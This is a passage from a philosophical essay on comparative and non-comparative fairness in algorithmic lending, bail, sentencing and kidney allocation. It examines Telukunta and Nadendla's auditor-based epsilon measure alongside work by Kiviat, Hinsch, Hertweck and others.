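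This is fairly convincing for a private lender that has promised nothing about how it will choose. It doesn't apply to the parole judge, because defendants do have a right to a decision based on the relevant facts. Creel and Hellman accept that specific rights like this can make arbitrariness wrong.

But if every lender uses the same algorithm, Jamila can't borrow from anyone. The same may happen if lenders use different algorithms trained on the same records. Suppose there are ten lenders, and each wrongly refuses one in five of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in five. On average, a good applicant gets two wrongful refusals either way, so sharing a model doesn't increase the total number of mistakes,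 but it concentrates them on the same people.

For this reason, Creel and Hellman recommend that lenders keep several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. This needn't make any decision more accurate, but if one model would wrongly reject an applicant, another might approve them.

Jamila's complaint is partly comparative, as one might expect when the remedy only spreads the mistakes around. She can object that she bears ten mistakes while other good applicants bear none, and that objection would disappear if every lender refused every good applicant. But she would still be unable to borrow for a house or a business. If people are due a reasonable chance at such things, as a child may be due a real chance to learn to read, she also has a non-comparative complaint that she lacks that chance.

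That complaint has little to do with arbitrariness. Someone whose score is poor for good reasons is just as shut out if every lender refuses her. Lenders can justify refusing her by the losses they expect, whereas they have no such justification for refusing Jamila. Even an expected loss may not justify excluding a person from borrowing altogether. It is also hard to say who has wronged a person shut out this way, because each lender refused only one loan. The complaint seems better directed at a regulator that allowed the whole market to depend on a single model than at any one bank.

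### Whether these are questions of fairness

People who use "fairness" only for comparative complaints can accept that the jaywalkers, Rosa and Jamila have been wronged and still deny that the algorithms were unfair to them. On this view, Fazelpour and Lipton are criticising fairness measures for failing to detect non-comparative wrongs, which the measures were never meant to detect. Criminal law already deals with excessive sentences and competition law with price-fixing, and researchers who study discrimination have enough work without taking on both.

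This is reasonable as a point about words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats the choice of word as less important than the complaints themselves. But the division of labour works only if someone else handles the remaining complaints. Competition law is a doubtful example. Michelson explains that American law prohibits firms from agreeing to raise prices together but not from raising them together without an agreement. If pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high on their own, prosecutors may have no agreement to prove.

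The narrow use of the word can also mislead people about what a fairness test covers. The bank that refuses all 200 applicants could truthfully say that its algorithm had passed several fairness tests. Applicants who would have repaid could not tell from that statement that none of the tests checked whether the bank should have lent to them.

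## Checking each decision against what the person is due

An inspector checking whether a bank should have lent to a particular applicant needs a separate judgment about that applicant to compare with the bank's decision. Telukunta and Nadendla built a fairness measure on this idea in *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020) and revised it in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021). Their measure uses an auditor, a person or rule that specifies what outcome each individual ought to receive. For instance, an auditor of college admissions might read a student's grades, projects and internships, decide whether to admit her, and compare that decision with the algorithm's.

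Fairness measures conflict, and even people trained in them disagree about them. Telukunta and Nadendla therefore involved auditors, who they think can more easily say what one person should get than judge whether a whole system meets a formula.

### Staying within ε of the auditor

Let x be a person's record, f(x) the outcome that the auditor says the person ought to get, and g(x) the outcome that the algorithm gives. The algorithm is non-comparatively fair, relative to that auditor, if for every x:

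|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the auditor will accept. If the auditor thinks a defendant should score 3 on a ten-point risk scale and ε is 2, any score from 1 to 5 passes. Telukunta and Nadendla require the gap to be strictly less than ε, but "at most ε" is easier to use with whole numbers, and the proofs still hold.

One person's case is enough to show a breach, whatever happened to anyone else. The measure therefore fails Ben-David and colleagues' test for comparative measures, as a non-comparative measure should. It is also strict, because an algorithm that matches the auditor on 9,999 people and is three points off on the last still breaches it at ε = 2.

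We can think of ε as an allowance for mistakes or as the width of a vague standard. Suppose a crime deserves anything from three to five years in prison. An auditor can express this by setting the standard at four years and ε at one, so that every sentence that passes is deserved.

### What closeness to the auditor guarantees

Telukunta and Nadendla's main result connects the measure to a simple version of individual fairness, in which people who count as similar must get outcomes no more than δ apart. If the auditor meets this condition and the algorithm's outcomes stay within ε of the auditor's, the algorithm's outcomes for similar people are at most 2ε + δ apart.

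The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a route with stops on the way. Take two similar people with records x and x′. To get from the algorithm's outcome for the first to its outcome for the second, we can go by way of the auditor's two answers:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)|

The first and last terms are each at most ε, because the algorithm is close to the auditor in both cases. The middle term is at most δ, because the auditor treats similar people similarly, so the total is at most 2ε + δ.

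On a ten-point risk scale with δ = 1 and ε = 2, the bound is 5. Suppose an auditor gives two similar defendants, Omar and Pete, scores of 5 and 6. The algorithm can give Omar 3 and Pete 8, each within two points of the auditor's score. Their scores are then five points apart, so no smaller bound would be correct.

Five points is a large gap when scores can differ by at most nine. If scores above 4 count as higher risk, as they did for ProPublica, the auditor puts both men in that category but the algorithm puts only Pete there. To guarantee that similar defendants get scores within three points of each other, the inspector would have to reduce ε to 1.

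If ε and δ are both zero, the result is the familiar argument that giving everyone exactly what they are due means treating identical people identically. The new version also allows for error.

Telukunta and Nadendla prove a similar bound for group measures, 2Mε + δ, where δ is now the gap between two groups under the auditor's answers. It also assumes that changing people's outcomes by at most ε changes the share of any group with a given outcome by at most M × ε. This assumption can make the bound useless. Suppose the auditor gives everyone in groups A and B a score of 4, while the algorithm gives everyone in A a 4 and everyone in B a 5. Every score is within one point of the auditor's, but the algorithm rates nobody in A and everybody in B as higher-risk. M must then be at least 1, which makes the bound at least 200 percentage points, when the largest possible gap is 100.

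### When the auditor is biased

An algorithm that stays close to a biased auditor will copy much of the bias. If the auditor's scores for two similar people are seven points apart and ε is 2, the algorithm's scores must be at least three points apart. Telukunta and Nadendla also prove this, and they accept that their measure is only as good as the auditor.

In one example, the bank and the auditor agree and are both wrong. Two applicants have equal merit, the bank approves one and refuses the other, and the auditor would have done the same, although neither applicant merits the result they received. The bank passes the ε measure perfectly, so the measure tests only agreement with somebody's view of what people are due, and that view may be mistaken.

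The auditor's view may itself be comparative. In another of their examples, the auditor would lend to people in one income group with a credit score of 550 and no outstanding debts, but would require a score of 700 and valuable collateral from people in the other. This policy resembles that of a bank that sets different requirements to equalise approval rates. An applicant from the second group with a score of 650 could object that the auditor's judgement about her depends on how her group does compared with the other.

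### Fair without being close

Telukunta and Nadendla are wrong to claim the converse as well, that an algorithm far from a fair auditor must violate individual fairness. An algorithm that gives every defendant a score of 5 satisfies individual fairness even with δ = 0, because similar people always get the same score. But if the auditor would give a defendant 10, the algorithm's score is five points too low. The same can happen with an algorithm that uses people's records. In a group where the auditor scores nobody above 7, an algorithm that adds three points to each of the auditor's scores keeps every difference between people but scores them all three points too high.

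The error is in the 2020 proof, which uses one person for whom the algorithm is within ε of the auditor and another for whom the gap between them is unbounded. But an algorithm breaches the measure whenever the gap exceeds ε, and a gap on a ten-point scale cannot exceed nine. The 2021 paper omits this proposition, though its abstract still states the converse.

The same reasoning does support a weaker claim: large errors lead to unequal treatment when they affect only one of two similar people. If the algorithm's score differs from the auditor's by seven points for Omar and by at most two for Pete, and the auditor's scores for the two men differ by at most one, the algorithm's scores for them differ by at least four.

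Telukunta and Nadendla illustrate the converse with a man who accused Apple of giving him a credit limit 20 times his wife's despite their similar profiles. New York's financial regulator investigated and later reported no unlawful discrimination. Their auditor would give $3,000 to customers with good scores who pay on time and $1,000 to the rest. On the man's account, the company departed from this rule and treated similar people differently. If it had instead given every customer a $50 limit, it would still have departed from the rule, but it would have treated everyone the same.

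### Yes-or-no decisions

The bound is no help with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or parole. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, two decisions are either the same or 1 apart. If ε is below 1, the algorithm must agree with the auditor about everyone, so it treats similar people just as the auditor does. If ε is 1, any algorithm passes. So no value of ε allows the algorithm to be only roughly right about individuals while still guaranteeing roughly equal treatment.

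Telukunta and Nadendla set ε at 1 for such decisions. Because their inequality is strict, this means complete agreement. The formula then gives a bound of 2 + δ, although two decisions can differ by at most 1. They acknowledge that every pair of people satisfies this bound, so they use the ten-point COMPAS scores instead to test individual fairness.

### Auditors made of rules

In their 2021 tests, Telukunta and Nadendla wrote short rules to serve as the auditor in place of people. Their rule for the German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 borrowers, approves people with savings above 500, a paid-up credit history and more than two years of employment. Their rule for the Adult income data, which covers 32,561 people from the US census, predicts an income above $50,000 for anyone with a university degree.

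These rules are hard to see as accounts of what people are due. Nobody deserves to have a high income predicted for them. One of the two COMPAS rules gives a 1, the label for likely reoffenders, to defendants with one to three prior offences who face a felony charge and to those with more than three who face a misdemeanour charge, and gives everyone else a 0. As printed, the rule classes a man with ten prior offences and a new felony charge as unlikely to reoffend.

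Telukunta and Nadendla first checked the rules for statistical parity and then compared the rules with the labels in each dataset. The table shows the absolute difference between groups in the share of people with the favourable result, in percentage points.

| Data | Groups | Gap under the auditor's rule | Gap in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sex | 5 | 13 |
| COMPAS | Race | 2 | 13 |
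| Adult income | Sex | 2 | 19 |
| Adult income | Race | 5 | 10 |
| German credit | Sex | 3 | 7 |
| German credit | Age | 7 | 14 |

The rules treat groups more equally than the labels do, and Telukunta and Nadendla conclude that none of the three systems satisfies statistical parity. But the labels they used are not an algorithm's decisions. In the COMPAS data, the label records whether a defendant reoffended within two years, and its 13-point gap by race is close to the difference in base rates that Chouldechova found. The Adult income label records what people earned. An invented rule that doesn't match such records is a poor predictor, but the mismatch doesn't show that any algorithm wronged anyone.

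They also calculated M from the observed differences between the rule and the labels, so the bound could add nothing to what they had already measured. Some of their upper bounds are negative because they kept the signs. For COMPAS and sex, they compare a gap of −0.13 with a bound of −0.29 and report a violation, since −0.13 is the larger number. But the proposition is about the size of the gap, and 0.13 is well within 0.29.

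### Four hundred human auditors

Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, renamed the measure a "latent assessment model" and applied it to judgments by real people, which the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had collected for a study published in 2018. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, race and criminal history, and participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

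Telukunta and Nadendla grouped similar descriptions into clusters and checked whether each worker gave the same answer throughout a cluster. No worker did so in every cluster, though most did in 80 to 90 per cent of them. The workers did worse on group measures. When groups were defined by sex, 64.5 per cent of workers satisfied none of statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration, and when they were defined by race, 90.5 per cent satisfied none. With only 50 cases per worker, some gaps would appear by chance, so these figures may overstate the workers' bias. Still, the proofs assume an auditor who already treats similar people and groups alike, and few of these workers did.

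The study also used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to try to learn the workers' rules so that software could apply them to new cases. The method predicted the answers of 249 workers with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Software that learned an auditor's rules this way would save the auditor from reading thousands of files, but it would also reproduce the auditor's inconsistencies and prejudices in every file.

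The larger problem is that Dressel and Farid asked workers what defendants would do, not what should happen to them. Someone may think a defendant is likely to steal again and still believe he should be released until his trial. A forecast close to the workers' forecasts therefore may not be close to anyone's view of what the defendant is due.

### Agreeing and disagreeing

Many people affected by a decision can't say exactly what the outcome should have been. A patient may not know how to score the quality of a donated kidney, but she can say whether she agrees with a decision about it. *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) examines how much an inspector could learn from such answers.

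An inspector learns little from disagreement when there are many possible outcomes. If someone rejects a risk score of 8, the score she would have given could be any of the other nine. Telukunta and Nadendla show that agreement rates are still enough to compare predictive values or overall accuracy between groups. To compare error rates, the inspector needs to know what the objectors would have chosen, so disagreement gives only a range in which the difference should lie.

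They tested estimates based on these limits on the same 400 workers, counting a worker as disagreeing with COMPAS whenever her prediction differed from its label. The average error was about 12 per cent for equal opportunity and 17 per cent for false positive rates. Nobody had asked the workers whether they agreed with COMPAS, and the test depended on the assumption that the workers had seen its labels.

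### Two surveys about kidneys

The group then studied kidney transplants. In the United States, about a fifth of the kidneys that surgeons recover from deceased donors are never transplanted, and several research teams have built tools to help surgeons decide which to accept. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the public about a tool that predicts how likely a patient is to accept a particular kidney.

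The researchers recruited 85 people through Prolific, a survey website, in December 2023, and analysed the answers of 75. Each participant saw ten donors and ten possible recipients for each donor, with the recipients' age, race and sex, the tool's predictions, and what the surgeon did. In one example, the tool's prediction was 97 per cent for a 78-year-old man who did not get the kidney and 59 per cent for the 43-year-old woman who did. Participants rated the tool's fairness from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair), first overall and then between older and younger, female and male, and Black and other recipients.

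Telukunta and colleagues inferred participants' preferred fairness measures from their ratings instead of asking them directly. They assumed that everyone mixes six group measures in some proportion, and estimated the mixture that best fitted the ratings. Equal accuracy got the largest weight (0.45 for age, 0.48 for sex and 0.38 for race). Equal opportunity got almost none, although the tool had gaps of about 0.5 on that measure for both age and sex. The researchers concluded that the public found the tool reasonably fair. But their method can only return a mixture of the six measures, even if a participant was thinking that a particular man should have received the kidney.

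Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, reported a second survey, again of 85 recruits and with much the same design, about a tool that surgeons across the country have used since January 2023. The tool predicts how long each patient would wait for another kidney and how likely the patient is to die first. In a pilot at 15 transplant programmes, the share of offers that surgeons accepted rose from 16.8 to 19.7 per cent. The estimated public verdict was 7 out of 7 for sex and for race, and 1 out of 7 for age. These verdicts come from a model fitted to participants' ratings, not from averaging the ratings.

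No respondent in either survey said what each patient should get, so the results can't test the ε measure. *Fair Kidney Placement*, the group's project page, lists the work on public preferences and the non-comparative measure as separate strands. The group has not yet done a study that compares people's answers about what each person is due with an algorithm's decisions.

### Comparing how far groups fall short

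A set of decisions can be biased even if each one is within a tolerance ε of what the person is due. Suppose 100 students all deserve a B. A teacher gives a B to the 95 in one group and a C to the 5 in the other. If ε is one letter grade, all 100 grades are within the tolerance, although the teacher has marked down every member of the smaller group.

This example comes from Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, but the numbers are not theirs. They ask how a group fairness measure could express a theory of justice, since such theories are mostly about what individuals should have. They answer that the theory sets an ideal for each person, which no real system achieves for everyone. Rather than expressing the theory, a group measure can be used to check whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

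An inspector therefore needs two checks. The first measures how far individuals are from the ideal. In the exam, the spread of marks is small because only five are wrong, so the results might pass as approximately just. The second compares the groups, whose average marks are a full grade apart.

The reverse can happen too. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin. Approval doesn't depend on an applicant's group, so the decisions pass the group check. But people who equally deserve a loan get opposite results, and the clerk ignores whether anyone can repay.

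On this account, the right group measure depends on the ideal. In the loan example, if everyone who would repay ought to get a loan, the algorithm fails 20 per cent of these people in each group, and equal opportunity compares those figures. If instead everyone ought to get a loan, the algorithm fails 44 of the 100 people in A and 62 of the 100 in B, and statistical parity compares those figures. Two inspectors who use different measures may therefore disagree about what individuals are due before they compare the groups.

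The ideal also determines what counts as a shortfall. Suppose people need at least 10 units of a medicine to survive. In one group, 95 people have 10 units each and 5 have none, an average of 9.5. In another, 95 people have 9 units each and 5 have 40, an average of 10.55. The second group has the higher average, but 95 of its members will die. Hertweck and colleagues use a similar example to argue that, if justice requires everyone to have enough, the inspector should compare the share of people in each group who don't have enough.

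Comparing averages can mislead even when the ideal is simple. If a teacher gives half of one group an A and the other half a C when all of them deserve a B, the group's average is still a B, the same as in a group whose members all got the B they deserved. Comparing average marks would not help the students who got a C, because other students' undeserved As cancel out their loss in the average. An inspector who wants to compare shortfalls has to count them separately from windfalls.

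This account uses both principles, since the ideal sets what each person is due and the group measure applies a comparative standard to the errors. But the ideal can itself be comparative. Under egalitarianism, which Hertweck and colleagues discuss, equally deserving people should all end up equally well off, so nobody can work out one person's ideal share without knowing about the others. The account also uses groups because a bias is hard to detect in a single case. It does little for someone like Jamila, whom every lender refuses because of her name, unless she belongs to a group that an inspector thinks to check.

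### Whether this is only accuracy

Engineers already measure accuracy by comparing an algorithm's output with the right answer for each person. Someone could object that the ε measure is just accuracy under another name. On this view, a bank that misjudges an applicant has made a mistake, but it has been unfair only if it made such mistakes more readily about some people than about others.

An accuracy check compares a prediction with what the person goes on to do, whereas the auditor's check compares the decision with what the person ought to get. The cameras that identify every jaywalker correctly are perfectly accurate, but any sensible auditor would set a sentence about ten years shorter. An auditor who thinks that a hospital bill is no reason to refuse a loan would object to Rosa's refusal even if she later defaulted. Conversely, if a bank lends to someone with an excellent record who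 then loses her job and defaults, the prediction was wrong, but an auditor with the same record would have made the same loan.

That last case shows an advantage of using an auditor. If the auditor sees only what the bank could have seen, later events can't explain a disagreement between them. The disagreement means that the bank should have treated that record differently, which is much closer to a complaint of injustice.

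The objection succeeds against most of the group's own studies, because the workers predicted reoffending and the Adult income rule predicts earnings. In their 2023 paper, Telukunta and Nadendla replace the true outcome with the critic's answer in the usual formulas for accuracy and error rates. If the critic is only guessing the outcome, the formulas measure accuracy against a less reliable source. The measure is about justice only when the critic judges what someone should get, and even then people who reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints can decline to call it a fairness measure.

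### Who may set the standard

Telukunta and Nadendla propose finding trustworthy auditors by comparing them with a benchmark, such as a trained expert whose biases are known. If the benchmark's judgments of similar people fall within δ of each other, and the auditor's must fall within δ′, then each of the auditor's judgments must be less than (δ′ − δ)/2 from the benchmark's. With δ = 1 and δ′ = 5, that means less than two points.

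This procedure can reject inconsistent auditors, but it can't show that an auditor knows what people are due. A benchmark that gives every defendant a 5 is consistent. An auditor who always answers 5 would match it and pass, and could then approve an algorithm that does the same. Somebody also has to choose the benchmark, which again raises the question of what people are due.

Asking more people doesn't settle it either. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) used feedback from lay users to adjust a model. Some participants' feedback made the model less fair by the measures the researchers had chosen, but those participants may have had a different idea of fairness. We could call their feedback poor only if we knew that the researchers' idea was better.

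The second kidney survey led to the same kind of conflict. Telukunta and colleagues estimated that the public found the tool completely unfair to older patients, but they sided with the doctors and defended the difference as clinically justified, because age strongly predicts death on the waiting list and after a transplant. They advised the organisation behind the tool to explain this to the public.

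They may have been right about the predictions. If older patients are more likely to die while waiting, a tool that hides this would serve them badly, and doctors know more about that risk than 85 people recruited through a survey website. But they also defend the difference by arguing that hospitals should get the most use from scarce kidneys. Doctors have no special authority to decide whether a 70-year-old should wait longer so that a kidney lasts for more years, because that is not a medical question. Patients have a better claim to be heard on it, and neither survey set out to recruit them.

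If a statute fixes the amount of a benefit, the statute serves as the auditor, and ε should be zero. For parole, a court can at least say which facts the judge must consider. In private lending, the law sets only a few limits, so anyone who checks a bank has to choose an auditor and defend the choice. An auditor who counts every unpaid debt would pass the bank that refused Rosa, but one who ignores hospital bills would fail it.

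## Whether a prediction from other people's records can give a person their due

Choosing an auditor settles which facts about a borrower should count, but someone still has to find those facts. One of them, whether she will repay, lies in the future, so a bank's algorithm estimates it from how people with similar records behaved. Borrowers often object that other people's behaviour has nothing to do with them. To assess that objection, we need to distinguish what determines the outcome a person is due from the evidence a bank uses to find it.

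### A score that falls because of other people's defaults

Suppose Nadia has three credit cards and has never missed a payment. The bank has records of 1,000 past customers who match her on every recorded feature. Of these, 900 repaid, so her score is 0.9. The bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.85. Before she applies, the bank adds the records of another 1,000 matching customers, of whom only 700 repaid. Now 1,600 out of 2,000 have repaid, so her score is 0.8 and the bank refuses her, although nothing in her own life has changed.

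Suppose the standard is that everyone who would repay a loan ought to get one. Nadia's claim then depends on whether she would repay, which is a fact about her. The claim may look comparative by Feinberg's test because new information about other people changed her result, but the other customers' defaults changed only the bank's estimate of whether she would repay. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a drug has failed in other patients may stop recommending it to a patient whose illness has not changed.

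Information about other people can be evidence of what a person is due or part of the standard that determines it. We can tell which by imagining that we already know everything about the person. If we knew that Nadia would repay, we wouldn't need the other customers' records. But when people are sharing a pie, knowing everything about one claimant doesn't tell us how large a slice she is due.

A comparative standard can also rely on evidence gathered about each person separately. In a cycling time trial, each rider starts alone and an official times her separately, but she wins the title only if her time is the fastest.

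A bank blurs the distinction if it makes the score the standard. If loans are due to people who score above 0.85, then other customers' repayments help to decide what Nadia is due, and she is right that she is being penalized for what they did. She also has no grounds to contest the refusal, since her score is 0.8. If the score is only evidence, she can offer better evidence, such as a contract for a new job.

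### People as cases and people in stories

Barbara Kiviat, the sociologist who surveyed Americans about lenders' data, argued more broadly in *Sociological Theory* in 2023 that the form in which organisations store information about people influences which kind of justice they consider. A database represents each person as a "case", a set of attributes such as age, income and number of late payments. Everybody has the same list of attributes with different values, so a computer can compare thousands of people at once. To find out whether courts punish Black defendants more heavily than white defendants for the same crime, for instance, a researcher needs records that label every defendant by race and offence.

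The records used for prediction leave out what people intended, what circumstances they faced and how one event led to another, all of which a story includes. Kiviat gives the example of a man who buys life insurance. If we treat him as a case, we might say that he is white and in his forties, and that 70 per cent of such men buy it. From a story, we might learn that he had just become a father and that a colleague had died suddenly.

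The details missing from a database can be the important ones for judging what someone deserves. A student who got every answer right seems to deserve an A until we learn that he stole the answer key. Someone who injured another person may deserve prison, but perhaps not if she was defending herself. We need to know why these people acted as they did and whether they could have done otherwise, but we don't need to know about anyone else. Databases therefore make comparative justice easier to check but leave out much of the information that non-comparative justice requires.

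Kiviat calls this influence an "affordance", a term from psychology and design. A chair affords sitting because its shape encourages people to sit on it, though they can also stand on it. Similarly, a table of cases encourages people to compare the cases but doesn't force them to.

Following one person over time can also reveal things that comparing them with others does not. Kiviat cites research by Carol Heimer on a hospital ward for newborn babies. The doctors compared each baby with the many others they had treated. Most parents had never seen such a sick baby, but they watched their own hour by hour and sometimes noticed things about its health that the doctors had not.

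Kiviat applies the argument to two groups who debate whether algorithms are fair. Researchers who develop fairness measures work with cases, and Kiviat finds that their definitions all compare people or groups. For example, a university may use an algorithm to predict the smallest scholarship that would persuade each student to enrol. A critic may think price sensitivity is the wrong basis for a scholarship, even if the university applies it equally, but these definitions cannot be used to make this objection.

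In debates about credit scores, American legislators, regulators and consumer advocates also worry about differences between racial groups, but they use stories to raise non-comparative complaints too. Besides medical debt, legislators have talked about older people who have low scores because they prudently avoided loans for decades, and who then pay more for insurance. Consumer advocates have described poor families who put off a winter heating bill and intend to pay it later, and a story about one such family is enough to make the complaint.

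Kiviat does not claim that stories are the better guide overall. Some rights depend on a bare fact, such as a person's country of birth. Stories are hard to compare in large numbers, so they can hide a pattern of discrimination, and an employer's account of his good intentions can make unequal treatment look harmless. Sometimes people need both records and stories. Records reveal racial differences in credit scores, and the history of racial oppression in the United States explains why those differences deserve special attention.

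The two examples fit the argument, but they can't show that the form of the data caused the difference. Fairness researchers and legislators also differ in training and purpose, and discrimination law gives researchers another reason to compare groups. Telukunta and Nadendla's ε measure also shows that a non-comparative measure can use ordinary database records. But it illustrates Kiviat's worry too, because an auditor who sees only the records has to give the honest student and the thief the same mark if their records are the same.

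Adding columns to a database helps up to a point. If one column records whether a debt came from a hospital, a lender can treat Rosa's debt differently without hearing her story. But somebody first had to realise that the distinction mattered, and they probably learned it from a story like hers.

### "Don't judge me by my group"

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) imagines an employer who hesitates to hire a well-qualified young woman because women leave senior jobs for family reasons more often than men do. She has never considered leaving, and she replies, "Don't judge me by my group!" Her complaint is non-comparative, because it would still be valid if the employer judged every applicant by their group.

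People say similar things about algorithms. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) report three experiments on how people judge algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included generalisation, arbitrariness and indignity. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues that courts' growing use of predictions drawn from whole populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

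Despite its name, individual fairness does not answer the young woman's complaint. Binns (2019) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that a model that satisfies it still generalises between people who share the same features. He therefore regards individual fairness as a special case of group fairness. Individualised justice, by contrast, requires decision-makers to assess each person case by case, as a unique individual.

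If we take that demand literally, nobody could meet it with other people's records. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 2²⁰ ways, just over a million, so a bank with 100,000 past customers will have no match for at least nine in ten of those combinations. The more fully the bank describes Nadia, the fewer past customers it can learn from, and if the description fits only her, it has no repayment records from anyone who matches.

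Ordinary judgment also depends on generalisations, so ignoring statistics wouldn't help. An employer who trusts a good reference assumes that people praised by former managers usually work well. The dispute is therefore largely about which generalisations are acceptable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions. Some philosophers would rule out inferences from membership of certain groups. Others would narrow the group by adding more detailed information. Benjamin Eidelson allows inferences even from race or sex, as long as the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices distinguish her from the group.

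On Eidelson's view, the young woman can reasonably object if the employer never looked at what she has done with her career, because he ignored evidence that she produced herself. Nadia can make the same objection if the bank counts her three cards but not her years of payments on them. If the bank does count them, it still relies on a generalisation that people who have paid reliably tend to continue, but it is drawing on what she chose to do. This is less help to an 18-year-old, who has had little chance to make choices that a bank could consider.

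Frederick Schauer and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that equality sometimes requires treating everyone the same despite their differences. A minimum voting age might be an example. Some 15-year-olds know more about politics than many adults, but a test of knowledge would give officials a way to exclude people they disliked. This is a comparative reason against assessing people individually, even though the age limit denies well-informed 15-year-olds a vote.

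Hinsch defends statistical inference more directly. People assessing a job applicant usually look for causes of good work, such as experience or ambition, and sex is not one of them. A scoring algorithm treats a feature as relevant if it correlates with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. Hinsch accepts this and would let sex count when it is predictive, on two conditions. The risk of misclassification must be reasonable for each individual, a non-comparative requirement, and equal across demographic groups, a comparative one.

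What matters for Hinsch is the risk of a mistaken prediction among people who receive the unfavourable one. In the loan example, the bank refuses 44 applicants in group A, of whom 12 would have repaid, and 62 in group B, of whom 6 would have. About 27 per cent of refusals in A are therefore mistaken, compared with 10 per cent in B. The algorithm breaches Hinsch's comparative requirement, to the disadvantage of A, even though applicants who would repay have the same 20 per cent chance of refusal in both groups.

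The 20 per cent figure is the one that matters to an applicant who knows she would repay. Hinsch discusses a similar case, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can calculate his own risk of a false alarm from the error rate for harmless passengers, but the security staff don't know that he is harmless. Hinsch thinks they may act on what they have reason to believe, even when the passenger knows better.

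That is hard to deny when the staff only want to search the passenger's bag. But it shows only that the staff are justified, which doesn't mean the passenger was due a search, and the justification becomes much weaker if the result is a year in jail. Hinsch deals with this separately, by requiring that the burdens on individuals be proportionate to what the scoring achieves. A low error rate would not satisfy the young woman either, because she is one of the errors and the employer could have asked about her plans.

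### The rules that human judges follow

A common reply is that human decision-makers also judge people by their groups, and often do it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Alex Albright's study of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges departed from the recommendations by demanding cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or to require money first. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. For most magistrates, a tree with no more than five questions in a row matched between 75 and 100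 per cent of their decisions.

The result is less striking given that the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of cases, so a rule of always refusing would have matched their decisions that often. The figures for the trees also leave out decisions that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that a human being who hears a case always looks afresh at the individual.

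It also shows that the magistrates followed different rules. In matched cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier cases 76 per cent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Defendants therefore had a strong comparative complaint. A single algorithm would have removed that complaint, whether or not it gave any of them what they were due.

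The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of the unexplained decisions. They traced every one to an error in the data, to charges in other counties that the data lacked, or to details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not include. Kiviat expects databases to lose details of this kind. So the reply that humans generalise too is right about much of what magistrates do, but a magistrate can respond to an unusual fact that comes up in the hearing, and an algorithm limited to the database cannot.

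### What someone has done and what they will do

What people deserve depends on what they have done or what they are like, but credit scores and COMPAS predict what they will do. Kiviat notes that research on algorithmic fairness has ignored this difference.

Suppose a thief deserves two years in prison, but the court gives him three because software predicts that he will steal again. He doesn't deserve the third year for the theft he committed, and he hasn't committed another. This objection applies whether the software learned from other people's records or only from his own. It also applies however accurate the software is, because even if he were certain to steal next year, he would not have done it yet.

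The same fact can be relevant both to predicting what a person will do and to judging what they deserve. An earlier conviction for theft may help predict another theft, and some people also think it makes a new theft more blameworthy. We can find out which reason a court is relying on by asking whether it would still count the conviction if the conviction predicted nothing.

The objection is strongest for punishments and rewards, and much weaker against a bank, which needs to know whether a borrower will repay. Doctors also have to predict, since a patient is due the treatment that will help her. Bail is harder to place because detention takes away the liberty of a person whom no court has convicted, even though the magistrate is not supposed to be punishing anyone. What the defendant is due depends on his right to liberty and on how great a danger justifies overriding it. A risk score can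 help to estimate the danger but can't set that threshold.

A long-running American dispute about car insurance shows how the two approaches can combine. On one view Kiviat describes, drivers with poor credit scores should pay more if they are likely to make more claims. On the other, they should pay more only if they have also behaved irresponsibly. A driver whose score fell because she lost her job would pay more under the first view but not the second. The second view combines the approaches because it still uses other people's records to predict claims but also requires the insurer to learn why her score fell.

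### Whether a human being must decide

Huq (2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*) describes how European law adopted the idea of a right to a human decision and American law began to move the same way, though no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. The right is hard to justify if people want a human decision only because they expect it to be more accurate than a machine's, since it may not be.

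The philosopher Linda Eggert gives a different reason in a 2025 article that is mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Eggert argues that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the capacity to recognise what matters morally in a situation, to reason about it, and to care about getting the decision right. Eggert leaves open exactly which decisions require this capacity. Sorting recycling doesn't, but when a court sentences someone, people's interest in a decision-maker who has it might be decisive.

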